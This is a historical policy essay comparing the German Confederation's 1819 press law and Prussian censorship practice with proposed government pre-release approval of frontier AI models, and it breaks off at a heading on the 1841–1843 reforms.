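# Approval before publication: the Carlsbad press law of 1819 and pre-release approval of frontier AI models

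## What is prior restraint, and why compare 1819 with AI releases?

Prior restraint is a rule or order that stops a work before it appears. The usual alternative is to let anyone publish and have the courts deal afterwards with whatever breaks the law. On 20 September 1819 the German Confederation, a league of some 38 states, adopted prior restraint for newspapers, periodicals and short books, and kept it until April 1848. As of December 2026, a bill pending in the US Congress, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Both cases raise the question of whether requiring state approval stops publication or moves it somewhere else.

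The German approval rule ran for more than 28 years across dozens of states, which is long enough to test the claim that such rules only move publication elsewhere.

### Prior restraint and punishment afterwards

A case from Württemberg, a kingdom in south-west Germany, shows how prior restraint differs from punishment after publication. In December 1814 J. J. Mäcken, a publisher notorious for reprinting other people's books, wanted to issue a petition by six of his competitors with hostile footnotes added. The six, who included Johann Friedrich Cotta of Stuttgart, were asking the Congress of Vienna to act against reprinting. Mäcken first had to apply to the censorship authority. Kawohl's *Commentary on Annotated Publishers' Petition to the Congress of Vienna (1815)* recounts that it let him publish on condition that he left out an offensive remark about Cotta. Under a system of punishment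 after publication, Mäcken would have printed the remark, his customers would have read it, and Cotta could have taken him to court.

When a work needs approval before publication, the burden falls on the author, who has to wait, and an official can block the work by not answering. When the state instead punishes after publication, the work is already out, and the state has to find the publisher, bring a case and win it.

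In a memorandum of January 1819, Martens, Hanover's envoy to the Confederation, weighed pre-censorship against reliance on the courts (Kreutzmann 2022, *Föderative Ordnung und nationale Integration im Deutschen Bund 1816–1848*). Pre-censorship (*Vorzensur*) was the German form of prior restraint, in which a censor read a text before it was printed. Martens preferred the courts in principle. He wrote that pre-censorship burdened publication with tiresome formalities and allowed officials to suppress writings that were harmless or that the public ought to see. But he found so many practical objections to relying on courts alone that he would not give up pre-censorship altogether. He thought states should use it gently, and only where they could not achieve their purpose without it.

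The press law that the Confederation passed eight months later was stricter. Its third article, translated in German History in Documents and Images' *Carlsbad Decrees*, barred states from relying solely on laws that punished offences after the fact. German officials could also review works already in print and ban or seize them, a practice called post-censorship (*Nachzensur*). Such a ban comes too late for copies already sold, so it falls somewhere between prior restraint and punishment after publication.

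Lawyers disagree about how broadly the term "prior restraint" applies. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the US Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a state law that let judges forbid future issues of a newspaper they had found scandalous. According to Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, the dissenters thought the term covered only bans on publishing without an executive official's advance approval, while the majority saw censorship in the Minnesota law too, because the editor would have to clear later issues with the judge. Meyerson's *Rewriting Near v. Minnesota* criticizes the Court for never defining the term. The dispute matters little here, because even the dissenters' definition covers rules that require an official's consent before publication. The 1819 rule did so, and so would pre-release approval of AI, which would require a public authority's consent before a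 developer publishes a model or a report on it.

### How the Confederation came to require approval

The Confederation's founding treaty of 1815 left the princes and free cities sovereign and joined them in a Federal Assembly, or Diet, a standing congress of envoys in Frankfurt. Austria presided. Eleven members had one vote each and the smaller ones shared six more, according to the *German Federal Act* in the same collection. The Confederation had no common government or parliament.

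The states shared a language and a book trade. Kawohl, in *Commentary on the Resolution on reciprocal copyright protection within the German Confederation*, quotes the Jena historian Heinrich Luden, who admired how booksellers in every region dealt with one another through Leipzig and could supply whatever a customer asked for. A book from one state could therefore reach readers in the others, while each state's authority over printers stopped at its border. That combination is much of the reason to ask whether writing blocked in one state moved to another.

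In the treaty the members had promised to work on uniform rules for press freedom, though Kawohl reads this as a non-binding declaration of intent. Meanwhile each state set its own rules. The grand duchy of Saxe-Weimar guaranteed a free press in its 1816 constitution, and a lively political press grew up there, much of it critical of the Confederation. In October 1817 nationalist students gathered at the Wartburg, also in the duchy, and burned books they considered reactionary. Austria and Prussia pressured the duchy, and in April 1818 it asked the Assembly for a federal press rule.

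Klemens von Metternich, who directed Austrian policy, did not want one at that point and preferred to leave the policing to each state. When the Assembly chose a committee on the subject that October, his envoy Buol got himself elected to it so he could delay the matter until Metternich had sent his views. Kreutzmann thinks the committee very likely never met. Martens's memorandum never came before the Assembly.

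On 23 March 1819 Karl Sand, a theology student from Jena, killed the playwright August von Kotzebue in Mannheim. Kotzebue was a loud critic of the student nationalists, who had burned one of his books at the Wartburg. It had recently come out that he was sending reports on German cultural affairs to the Russian tsar, and Sand considered him a traitor. The historian George S. Williamson, in his encyclopedia article *Carlsbad Decrees*, calls the murder "a perfect pretext", since Metternich was already trying to clamp down on the student fraternities. Kreutzmann's documents fit that reading. Officials in Vienna were considering a federal law against the press as early as January 1818, more than a year before the murder, even if it somewhat reduced the sovereignty of the states. The murder seems to have made such a law politically possible.

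Metternich agreed a common line with the Prussian king at Teplitz on 1 August. From 6 to 31 August, ministers from ten states that Austria and Prussia had selected met in the spa town of Carlsbad and drafted the laws. Buol laid the drafts before the Federal Assembly on 16 September and asked for a decision in four days. Federal law required the envoys to get instructions from their governments first, and four days was too short for that, but the Assembly voted on 20 September anyway. Its official minutes recorded a unanimous vote, while several envoys' reservations went into a secret protocol.

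The press law was one of several measures. The university law placed a state commissioner at every university and required governments to dismiss teachers who spread subversive doctrines. The investigation law created a federal body to investigate revolutionary activity, and a further order let the Confederation act against member states that failed to suppress it. The press law was initially set to last five years, and the Assembly renewed it in 1824.

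### What it means to publish an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available. The category shifts as the field advances, so any rule about it must set a threshold. A bill introduced in September 2025 set one based on computing power, high enough to exclude routine commercial systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer with such a model might publish three different things, which behave very differently once they are released.

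The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and modify it by training it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball would treat a person who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the modified model, which suggests how much control the weights give to whoever has them. Nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them, just as nobody can recall a printed book that has left the shop, but another copy of the weights costs almost nothing to make.

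Hosted access means the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer can end this access at any time, and a government can force it to do so. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration compelled Anthropic to withdraw its two strongest models (Lee 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The book trade of 1819 had no real counterpart, and the nearest would have been a book that people could read only on the publisher's premises.

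This difference affects the case for approval in advance. An authority that wrongly approves a hosted model can withdraw it later, although any harm done in the meantime remains, but it cannot withdraw open weights once they are released. The Confederation's argument that later punishment was "not sufficient" for pamphlets is therefore considerably stronger for open weights than for hosted access.

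A technical report is a developer's published account of how it built and tested a model and how the model behaved. It is ordinary text, and of the three it comes closest to what a censor read in 1819. Some legislators want developers to publish more of these reports. The FRONTIER Act, another bill now before Congress, would require a report on the capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risks of each new frontier model, with redactions for trade secrets and security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A report can convey methods without releasing the model. A rival company with enough computing power could learn from it how to train a similar model, but most readers could not build anything with it. Refusing approval for one of the three does not block the other two unless the rule also covers them.

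Two American groups that oppose heavier regulation of AI compare it to the press. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) describes models as information products, closer to publishing or speech than to the drugs that regulators approve before sale. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, places AI in a line with the printing press and the camera. The comparison holds well for technical reports but only partly for models, because a pamphlet can at most persuade or instruct a reader, whereas a model can carry out some of the work itself, such as writing and running software. A defender of approval could accept everything these groups believe about speech and still argue for approval on the grounds that models can act.

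### Stopped, delayed, altered or moved

When an authority refuses a work, four things can happen to it:

- Stopped: the work never reaches the public in any form. Texts that authors abandon or never write, because they expect a refusal, belong here too.
- Delayed: the same work appears in the same place, but later. In late June 2026, as Lee reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for the US government's approval, and a wait of that kind is a delay if it ends in a release.
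- Altered: the work appears where its author intended, with changes that the authority demanded or that the author made to satisfy it. Mäcken's pamphlet is an example.
- Moved: the blocked material reappears in another place, form, length or channel. The general term for this is displacement. In 1979 the US government obtained an injunction against a magazine article that it believed would reveal information about nuclear weapons, and the court lifted the order after the same information came out elsewhere.

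A work can be moved, delayed and altered at once. A pamphlet, for example, might come out in a neighbouring state three months late and without its sharpest page. A long enough delay can also amount to stopping publication, as when a comment on next week's election appears next year with every word intact. For an AI model, a delay of some months can matter a good deal when competitors release new ones every few weeks.

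The claim that approval "only moved publication elsewhere" therefore requires that most refused works reappeared, that they reached roughly the readers they would have had anyway, and that few authors gave up beforehand. Evidence that some banned books circulated widely establishes none of this. That evidence is also skewed, because a book printed in another state left copies for libraries to keep, while a manuscript that its author put in a drawer may have left nothing. Counting only the works that survive therefore overstates how often publication moved rather than stopped.

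### What one historical case can show

A single case can show that something is possible and how it happened. If German publishers regularly took refused manuscripts across a border, then an approval rule does not guarantee that refused works stay unpublished, and the publishers' methods show what a rule-maker would have to anticipate. One case can also refute a sweeping claim. A few well-documented works that the censor suppressed would disprove the claim that approval never stops anything.

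The 1819 case cannot supply a rate that carries over to other times and technologies. We also cannot observe the German Confederation without the press law, and the other decrees passed on the same day make the law's effect harder to separate. If a professor stopped writing about politics in 1820, the cause may have been the censor, the commissioner at his university, or fear of the investigators. Williamson writes that the immediate effect of the decrees as a whole was to stifle liberal political expression, but he also warns against overstating their impact, since governments applied them unevenly and opposition writers became skilful at getting around the censors. Both judgements can be right, but neither isolates the effect of requiring approval before printing.

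Dozens of governments enforced the same federal rule, some more strictly than others, so historians can compare strict states with lenient ones that shared a language and a book trade. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after one, although the states also differed in wealth, politics and number of printers.

Whether the result applies to AI depends on whether the conditions behind it still hold. A German author whose work was refused could look for a nearby state with its own printers and the same readers, where a printer needed little more than a hand press and paper. Training a frontier model takes computing power that few companies can afford, although copying an existing one takes only a download. The German record is probably a better guide to how finished models would spread than to whether a blocked developer could start again somewhere else.

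## What did the 1819 press law require?

Only three of the press law's ten articles set rules for the people who wrote, edited, published or sold printed works. The other seven bound governments. The drafters seem to have worried more about neighbouring governments that would let authors print than about the authors themselves.

### Which works needed approval

Article 1, the core of the law, barred anyone in the Confederation from sending two classes of work to press without prior approval from the state's authorities. The first was everything that appeared as a daily paper or in issues or instalments (*heftweise*), however long it ran. The second was every other work of up to 20 sheets.

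A sheet (*Bogen*) is the large piece of paper that goes through the press and that the binder then folds. In the common octavo format it makes 16 pages, so the 20-sheet limit came to 320 pages. An octavo book of 320 pages needed approval just as a leaflet did, but one that ran on to a 21st sheet did not, at least under federal law. The limit was 160 pages in quarto, where a sheet makes 8 pages, and 480 in the smaller duodecimo, where it makes 24. Article 1 did not distinguish by subject, so it covered poems and sermons as well as political writing.

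The law required approval for works published daily or in instalments, whatever their length, and for other works of no more than 20 sheets. J. H. Robinson's 1906 translation, which Hanover Historical Texts Project's *Carlsbad Resolutions* (1996) reproduces, merges these two classes, applying the rule to works that appear daily "or as a serial not exceeding twenty sheets of printed matter". That wording would exempt one-off pamphlets and long serials. In the German text, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Karlsbader Beschlüsse*, the words *deßgleichen solche* ("likewise those") introduce the short works as a separate class. The newer translation in the *Carlsbad Decrees* keeps the two classes apart. Robinson also omitted six of the ten articles, including the one that limited the law to five years.

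Books of more than 20 sheets stayed under the law of each state. A state could censor those as well, so the federal rule set a minimum. If another state complained about a long book, the government that received the complaint had to pursue the author or publisher in its own name and under its own procedures. The Confederation therefore accepted punishment after publication for long books. The articles give no reason for the 20-sheet limit. The drafters probably thought that long books cost more, took longer to produce and reached fewer people, and so were less likely to cause trouble in the week they appeared. The limit also gave authors a reason to pad shorter texts past 20 sheets.

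### What each government had to set up

Article 3 denied that punishment after publication was sufficient. It did not abolish the existing laws against press offences, but a state could no longer rely on them alone for the two classes of publication in article 1. This mattered most for states with a free press, such as Saxe-Weimar, whose government might otherwise have argued that its courts could deal with offensive newspapers.

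Article 2 left the method to each government, provided it fully achieved the purpose of article 1. Article 8 gave governments two months, until 20 November 1819, to report their arrangements to the Federal Assembly. Prussia issued its own, stricter edict within a month.

The law does not use the word *Censur*. It does not name an office to read manuscripts, set a deadline for decisions or give authors a way to appeal a refusal. It also does not list grounds for refusal, although articles 4 and 6 describe the kinds of writing for which a state might have to answer.

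This looseness probably made the law easier to accept, since each government could use the officials it already had. It also let governments apply the law differently. Bavaria censored newspapers and periodicals under its own constitution and never introduced approval for other short works, although article 1 required it.

German authorities had required inspection before printing long before 1819. According to *Die Preußische Preßgesetzgebung*, a survey of Prussian press law from the 1840s by the Prussian official Franz Hugo Hesse, decrees of the Holy Roman Empire in 1524, 1525 and 1530 already required an official to inspect every work before printing. The Empire was a loose union of German territories that ended in 1806. The territorial rulers often did not carry out the decrees, and the Empire had to keep repeating them. Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussia, did not introduce censorship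 before printing until 1654, and it applied only to theological works.

Under the Empire, imperial prosecutors could take a book and its author to the imperial courts if local authorities neglected their duty, and anyone who thought a censor had treated them unjustly could complain to the same courts. The drafters of 1819 replaced the first remedy with a stronger one but did not replace the second.

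### How the states became liable to one another

The substitute was shared liability, in articles 4 to 6. Without it, a government could please its own printers and liberals by tolerating an opposition newspaper whose attacks fell on Austria or Prussia. A strict government acting alone could ban the paper at home, but the paper would still appear next door, and the strict government's subjects would still find copies.

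Article 4 made each state answerable for every publication in the two approval classes that appeared under its supervision, if the publication injured the dignity or security of another member state or attacked its constitution or administration. The state had to answer both to the offended party and to the Confederation as a whole. This follows from article 1, since a government that has to approve a newspaper before it appears can hardly disclaim what the newspaper prints.

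Under article 5 the members solemnly promised each other to supervise newspapers, periodicals and pamphlets with "vigilant earnestness", to prevent complaints among themselves as far as possible. A censor who took this seriously had to read a manuscript with foreign courts in mind as well as his own. In a small duchy, he would have had reason to strike out a remark about the Austrian police even though it might be harmless there.

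Article 6 gave the Federal Assembly two ways to act when supervision failed.

- A government that felt injured by a work printed in another state first had to try friendly consultation and diplomatic correspondence. If that failed, it could complain to the Assembly, which had to send the complaint to a committee. If the complaint proved justified, the Assembly had to order the immediate suppression of the work and, for a periodical, of all further issues.
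- The Assembly could also act without any complaint. If a committee it had appointed judged that a work in the two approval classes ran counter to the dignity of the Confederation, the security of a member state or the peace of Germany, the Assembly could suppress it on its own authority. Nobody could appeal, and the governments concerned had to carry out the order.

The English text in the *Carlsbad Decrees* omits two points about the first procedure. In the German, the complaint had to prove justified, and the order suppressed the offending work as well as later issues. These points make the procedure look a little more like a court case, although neither procedure gave the author or publisher a role.

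The Assembly could therefore suppress a newspaper or other work in every state at another government's request, even after a local censor had approved it. This post-censorship let stricter governments restrict what was published in more lenient states.

Baden's government gave the official reasoning in a statement to the Assembly on 16 August 1824, which the Karlsruher Zeitung printed that month. It said it had always tried to curb abuse of the press because the Confederation could not stay united if its members remained exposed to insolent attacks from other member states without quick and effective redress. It added that nobody should be able to use German literature to estrange the German peoples from one another. Baden had to please Vienna, which gave it good reason to argue this way, but the argument is coherent and is the best short account of the purpose of articles 4 to 6.

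### Editors, publishers and booksellers

Article 7 freed authors, publishers and others from further responsibility for a work they had brought out in accordance with the rules. The Assembly's suppression orders were to apply only to writings. A publisher who had obtained approval might lose the edition, but nobody could prosecute him for its contents. This protection gave him a reason to use the censor instead of a secret press.

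The same article made an exception that is hard to reconcile with the promise. When the Assembly suppressed a newspaper or periodical, its editor could not edit a similar publication in any German state for five years. The text does not exempt editors who had printed only what the censor approved. Editors therefore had reason to be more cautious than the censor, because they, unlike him, could lose their living if Austria complained. The rule also kept a banned editor from restarting the paper under another name in another German state.

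The Assembly used this power in 1832 to suppress the *Annalen*, a periodical edited by Carl von Rotteck, a Freiburg professor and one of the best-known liberals in Baden. No state was to let Rotteck edit a similar publication for five years. Every government was to ban the sale of the *Annalen*, announce the decision in its official gazette and report its compliance to the Assembly within four weeks. The Assembly had no police of its own and used these reports to check on governments that might prefer to do nothing. Oldenburg, at the other end of Germany, published the decision in its official collection alongside the *Verordnung vom 10.09.1832*.

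Article 9 required every printed work in Germany, including books of more than 20 sheets, to carry its publisher's name. Newspapers and periodicals also had to carry the editor's name, partly so that the authorities could identify an editor they wanted to bar. The law did not require the author's name, so anonymous writing remained legal as long as the work carried the required names. The authorities had to seize any work without them as soon as it appeared, and those who distributed it faced a fine or prison. The penalty for distributors reached booksellers, who had shops and stock and were easier to find than a printer working in secret.

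The names given for a paper did not always show who was responsible for it. In March 1832 the Assembly suppressed the *Neue Zeitschwingen*, a Hanau paper, and a closer inquiry later identified who had been responsible for it, according to the same Oldenburg notice.

### Five years that became twenty-eight

Article 10 limited the law to five years from 20 September 1819. Before it expired, the Assembly was to examine thoroughly how to fulfil the founding treaty's promise of uniform rules on press freedom, and then decide definitively on the lawful limits of that freedom. The provision presumably made it easier for reluctant governments to agree, because their envoys were accepting an emergency measure with an end date and a commitment to replace it.

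The law still had no replacement by August 1824. On the 16th, five weeks before it was due to lapse, the Austrian envoy Baron Münch-Bellinghausen raised the matter in the Assembly. Its members had already heard his proposals in a confidential session. According to the minutes in the Karlsruher Zeitung, he asked them to consider whether the measures of 1819 could lapse without evident harm to the general welfare or had to be renewed. The emperor, citing reports from the federal investigators in Mainz, found it alarming that secret associations had persisted and even spread in a period of complete outward calm.

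That argument is difficult to answer because under it quiet was a reason to keep the restrictions, and unrest would obviously have been one too. The Grand Duchy of Hesse argued similarly in its statement, also in the Karlsruher Zeitung, that people had repeatedly shown themselves inclined to abuse the press even under the restrictions, and that the public mood had not calmed enough to remove them. It said that governments could decide when to lift or change them in the light of future experience. Baden gave a more practical reason for consenting: the members obviously could not finish a definitive law by 20 September.

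The Assembly resolved that the press law would stay in force until the members agreed on a definitive one, as the Karlsruher Zeitung reported on 1 September. This changed the law much more than a second five-year term would have. Under article 10 the law ended unless the Assembly acted, so those who wanted to keep it had to win a decision. From 1824 a government that wanted to keep it needed only to withhold its agreement to a successor. The members never agreed on one, and the provisional law ran for another 23 years and seven months. This renewal is the part of the law's history most relevant to anyone who thinks an expiry date will keep an approval rule temporary.

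### The tightening of 1832

The July Revolution of 1830 in Paris set off unrest in several German states, and some governments relaxed their control of the press. Baden's government and parliament agreed in 1831 to abolish censorship, but the Confederation pressured Baden into giving up its new press law and restoring censorship in 1832.

A committee of the Baden parliament's second chamber objected the following year. In its report, printed in the minutes of the *XLII. öffentliche Sitzung der II. Kammer* of 19 August 1833, the committee pointed out that the federal decisions of 1819 and 1824 were already in force in 1831, when Baden and other governments had found greater press freedom compatible with their federal duties. Some of those governments now read the same texts the opposite way. The committee was arguing for press freedom and chose its evidence accordingly, but it was right about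 the dates. The wording of the press law did not change between 1831 and 1833, but the larger powers became less willing to let a small state interpret it loosely.

The Confederation added new rules in the summer of 1832, after a large liberal demonstration at Hambach in the Bavarian Palatinate. The text is in German History in Documents and Images' *The Six Articles (June 28, 1832) and the Ten Articles*. The law of 1819 had governed printing inside the Confederation, so a German text printed in France or Switzerland had needed no federal approval. Article 1 of the Ten Articles, which the Assembly adopted on 5 July, prohibited anyone from distributing a German-language newspaper or short political work that came from outside the Confederation without the approval of the government in whose territory it was to circulate. The twenty-sheet threshold stayed the same. Unlike the old rule, the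 new one applied only to political content, but it controlled circulation as well as printing, and distributors faced prosecution along with anyone else who broke it.

The other measure affecting the press concerned parliamentary debates. Parliaments in several states met in public and printed their proceedings, which gave opposition speakers a way into print. In 1824 the Assembly called for rules of procedure to prevent abuses of this kind. The Six Articles of 28 June 1832 again committed governments to keep the debates and their publication within limits that would not endanger the peace of any state or of Germany.

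### Repeal in 1848

Approval before printing ended within a few weeks in the revolution of 1848. On 3 March the Federal Assembly left each state free to abolish censorship, which ended the minimum requirement that article 1 had imposed since 1819. Austria announced the end of censorship on 14 March. Prussia granted press freedom and issued a new press law on 17 March, the date in the title of Berbig's *17. March 1848, Friday* (2021). On 2 April the Assembly repealed the exceptional laws it had passed since 1819, including the press law.

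The elected National Assembly in Frankfurt then wrote the opposite principle into law. Section 13 of its Basic Rights of 27 December 1848, in *Grundrechte des Deutschen Volkes 1848*, gave every German the right to express opinions freely in speech, writing, print and images. It forbade limiting press freedom through preventive measures, above all censorship, under any circumstances. The drafters of 1819 had used the same term, *vorbeugende Maßregeln* (preventive measures), to justify article 3.

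## How did approval before printing work from day to day?

The federal law left the method to each government, so the working details have to come from individual states. Prussia is the best one to follow because it was among the strictest, it was the largest market for German books, and a great many of its censorship files survive. *Preußens Zensurpraxis von 1819 bis 1848 in Quellen* (Holtz, 2015) contains 778 documents, most of them printed for the first time, with a long introduction. The files are mostly about disputes and hold hardly a trace of manuscripts that passed without trouble, because a provincial governor normally heard of a manuscript only when someone complained about the censor's decision.

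### What Prussia added to the federal rule

The Prussian edict of 18 October 1819 dropped the twenty-sheet limit, so a 900-page treatise needed approval just as a newspaper did. So did theatre bills, school programmes, calendars and wedding poems. Clemens, Horn and colleagues, in a volume comparing censorship across Europe, describe the result as total pre-censorship. In 1832 a Berlin censor found that he could define the part of his work called local censorship only as whatever did not go through the book trade. His examples included new songs, opera texts, exchange-rate lists, menus, wine lists and visiting cards, though he admitted that he had seen very few visiting cards.

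Three ministries shared responsibility for censorship. The foreign ministry oversaw newspapers, political periodicals and larger works on politics and recent history. The ministry of culture oversaw theology and scholarship, and the interior ministry oversaw the rest. The governor of each province (*Oberpräsident*) proposed censors, and the ministers' main task was to appoint them. The ministers did not read manuscripts.

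A new board in Berlin, the *Ober-Censur-Collegium*, stood between the governors and the ministers. It supervised the censors, heard appeals and decided whether booksellers could sell works printed abroad. The king appointed eleven founding members, several of them friends of Goethe or Schiller. He gave them no budget, no offices, no staff and no rules of procedure, and they did the work on top of their normal posts.

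### One manuscript

Suppose a schoolteacher in Breslau finished a 200-page history of Silesia in 1826. He or his publisher would have taken the manuscript to the house of the province's censor for historical works, not to a government office, because the censor had a job during the day and read manuscripts at home in the evening. The censor was quite possibly a professor at the local university.

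The censor could pass the text, refuse it, or strike out passages and single words. He wrote his decision, his name and the date on the manuscript and added an official seal. He did not have to give written reasons. From the end of 1824, his fee was three silbergroschen a sheet, payable directly to him. A 200-page octavo book takes 13 sheets, so the fee was 39 silbergroschen, a little over one thaler. The burden on the author therefore came mostly from delays and cuts to the text.

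A censor who approved a book gave it the imprimatur, the permission to print. The publisher then had to print exactly the text the censor had approved and submit any later change to him. If the censor had cut something, the publisher had to close the gap so that readers could not see the cut. The publisher kept the signed manuscript in case anyone later asked whether the printed book matched it. The permission lapsed after a year, and a publisher who had not printed the book by then had to submit the text again.

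The rule against leaving gaps where censors had cut text makes altered works much harder to count than refused ones. Readers could have seen from a blank space that an official had intervened, but a book with its gaps closed looks complete.

A teacher who objected to the decision could complain to the governor and, if that did not settle the matter, to the board in Berlin. The federal law had given authors neither option.

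Newspapers went through the same steps much faster. Editors and printers often waited at the censor's desk late into the evening, pressing him for a decision so that they could print overnight. Berlin's two private newspapers, the *Vossische Zeitung* and the *Haude- und Spenersche Zeitung*, had to submit even articles they wanted to reprint from the official *Staats-Zeitung*, and had only a short time each day to do so. Ludwig Rellstab, the *Vossische*'s music critic, calculated that this put them about 36 hours behind the official paper. He wrote that the *Vossische* had lost 400 copies in circulation after the July Revolution of 1830, when demand for news should have raised it. Rellstab was pleading for his own paper, and other causes may have contributed, but the delay gave readers an obvious reason to switch.

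### Approval that had to be won again

The imprimatur did not bind censors in other provinces. If a publisher in Cologne also wanted to bring out the Breslau teacher's history, a censor in the Rhine province had to read it again and could decide differently. Officials called this repeat review *Rezensur*.

German-language works printed abroad needed a separate permission for sale, the *Debit*, which only the Berlin board could give. They needed it even when a Prussian bookseller had published them through his own foreign branch and a foreign censor had already passed them. Ministers could also order post-censorship of a book that a Prussian censor had approved.

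Books approved in another German state could still face review in Prussia, as happened to Friedrich Arnold Brockhaus, a Leipzig publisher famous for his encyclopaedia. In May 1821 the Prussian king ordered a repeat review of everything Brockhaus published. Brockhaus petitioned him that autumn, and the chancellor, Karl August von Hardenberg, at first advised against relief. By the following spring Hardenberg had changed his mind, and on 9 May 1822 he told Brockhaus that the king had decided to lift the order. The interior minister, Friedrich von Schuckmann, objected on 18 May, and the king reversed his decision the same day. Brockhaus died in August 1823. That December, after his sons had promised to run the firm in a way that gave no further cause for the order, the king lifted it for everything except one periodical.

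The order made every title from one firm slower and riskier to sell in its best market. This gave the firm a reason to be careful about what it published, even if no censor objected to any particular book.

### Censors without salaries or instructions

Prussia wanted to check everything in print but at first spent almost nothing on it. When the governor of East Prussia asked in 1819 whether officials had a civic duty to serve as censors, Schuckmann answered that nobody could be forced into work that was often annoying, laborious and risky. Newspaper and local censors collected fees from publishers. Until the end of 1824, the censors of scholarly books instead sent the state a quarterly account of what they had read. After that, they too charged publishers by the sheet. None of them drew a salary for the work. Johann Bogislaw Grano, who handled Berlin's local censorship alongside his duties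 at police headquarters, cleared about 340 thalers a year from it.

Grano also read some twenty non-political periodicals. At the end of 1829 he approved an article that praised freedom of the press, which displeased the king. Grano blamed the volume of work and the way printers and editors pushed their papers through. His governor took his side and proposed dividing the job among three people.

Almost every governor asked Berlin for written criteria that would tell censors what to refuse. The ministers declined to write any and tried to hand the task to the governors, who also declined, partly because further conspicuous restrictions would only invite public criticism. The governor of Brandenburg suggested a board of censors in each province, so that censors could at least discuss difficult cases, but the ministers rejected that too and left each censor to decide alone. In 1831 the minister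 of culture, Karl von Altenstein, conceded that no instruction could be definite enough to achieve the purpose of censorship, which depended mostly on the censor's judgement and good will.

Newspaper censors did get some guidance. In January 1820 Hardenberg sent the governors a confidential circular on how newspapers should report foreign affairs, particularly those of France, and asked them to pass it on by word of mouth where possible. In April he added more detailed directions, which even covered the wording of reports. An editor could therefore break rules he had no way of knowing.

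The lack of criteria probably suited the ministers better than the censors, because it left the censor to blame when something offensive got through. An order of 28 December 1824 confirmed that a publisher could claim compensation if the state banned a book that a censor had approved, but added that the publisher should claim first from the censor. Early in 1825 every subject censor in Magdeburg asked to resign. One of them, Schulenburg, pointed out that judges did not pay for wrong judgments and also had colleagues to consult. Within about a month the government had withdrawn the clause and asked the Magdeburg censors to stay.

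Censors remained hard to recruit. Several Breslau professors turned the job down in 1820, some of them because they did not want to censor their colleagues. In 1823 a schoolteacher in Erfurt refused to censor political papers. He wrote that politics was like a weathervane at night, which keeps turning although nobody can see where the wind comes from. He accepted the post in 1834 and left it as soon as the interior minister criticised him. In September 1847 the Federal Assembly's minutes recorded that almost no state had found enough capable censors in nearly thirty years.

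This shortage limited what the government could do about a censor who let too much through. In 1840 the Berlin board opposed the permanent appointment of Eduard von Lauer-Münchhofen, saying that no censor in Prussia had drawn as many complaints. The ministers kept him on, because dismissing respectable men for early mistakes would deter others from becoming censors. In Königsberg the police president, Bruno Erhard Abegg, censored the local newspaper so mildly that in 1841 the king had him removed as censor, but asked that his own part in the decision be kept secret. Abegg's replacement was so incompetent that Abegg was back within three months. Abegg lost the post for good before the reform of July 1843.

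What happened to a manuscript depended heavily on which censor read it. Berlin writers complained that provincial censors were far more liberal than those in the capital. The government never intended this variation. Because of it, any single statement about the strictness of Prussian censorship is unreliable.

### Who obtained an exemption

The edict of 1819 suspended existing exemptions from censorship, and some of the institutions that lost them immediately asked for them back. In March 1820 the king let the Academy of Sciences in Berlin remain responsible for its own publications, as a sign of his trust in its judgement and loyalty.

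The university town of Halle ran a more elaborate campaign. Within five days early in 1820, editors, printers, booksellers and professors submitted separate petitions. The *Allgemeine Literatur-Zeitung*, a leading review journal, had moved there from Jena after the king promised it complete freedom from censorship in 1803. Its owner, Christian Gottfried Schütz, insisted that the promise be kept, and by the end of 1820 he had established that the journal's editors would remain its censors. The university wanted its works censored in Halle, because the new edict would have sent every manuscript to Magdeburg. Local printers and booksellers feared the delay would drive business to nearby Leipzig, in Saxony. They won as well. The officials in Berlin who supported them mentioned that Halle's students had kept out of the recent political agitation, so the exemption also served as a reward.

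The Catholic theologians at Bonn made a similar request. The edict would have required them to submit their scholarly work to church censors under the bishops, and they warned that every learned work would then go unpublished. They proposed to censor themselves instead. The governor passed on their request, but the ministers left it for more than three years and then filed it in January 1824 without granting it.

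The successful applicants had an earlier royal promise, a commercial argument or a record of political loyalty, none of which gives a censor any evidence of whether a particular text is harmful.

### What the censors protected

Governments across Europe named much the same things to protect: the state and its rulers, religion, public morals and the honour of private persons. In Prussia, the list of subjects requiring special care kept growing, often through short instructions issued in response to events.

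- **Foreign policy.** In May 1826 Schuckmann told newspapers that appeals for the hungry population of Greece must not endorse the Greek fight for independence.
- **Social questions.** The Berlin board told provincial newspapers not to report on emigration, so that poor readers would not think of leaving. In 1844 censors received instructions on reporting the revolt of the Silesian weavers.
- **Religion.** The government wanted no polemics that would offend its Catholic subjects or stir up trouble between the churches. Religious writing made up one of the largest shares of the censors' work right up to 1848.
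- **The royal family.** In 1834 the minister of the royal household offered to check writings about the court himself.
- **Public morals.** Censors looked closely at publications on drink, including those of the temperance societies, which many senior officials supported.

After the July Revolution the government sought to limit the size and number of newspapers as well as their content. The Breslau publisher Korn, whose *Schlesische Zeitung* was carrying more local news, got permission from the ministry of culture to print on a larger page. The king wrote indignantly that a bigger newspaper encouraged an appetite for reading that led to literary idleness and half-education, and let everyone feel entitled to judge matters that needed mature study. He made the ministry withdraw its permission and ordered officials to reduce the number of periodicals gradually.

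Lending libraries received similar attention because poorer people borrowed books that they could not afford to buy. In a circular of 19 March 1842, which Holtz prints in the second part of the edition, the interior minister, Gustav von Rochow, argued that these libraries influenced the public more than bookshops and newspapers combined. He wanted them to exclude even legal books whose contents might harm half-educated readers. He admitted that most of the police officials who checked the libraries' catalogues, especially in small towns, could not be expected to judge literature competently. His answer was to encourage private societies that would help with the checking and open their own libraries.

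As with the twenty-sheet rule, officials worried more about how many people could get hold of a text, and which people, than about what it contained.

### The reforms of 1841 to 1843

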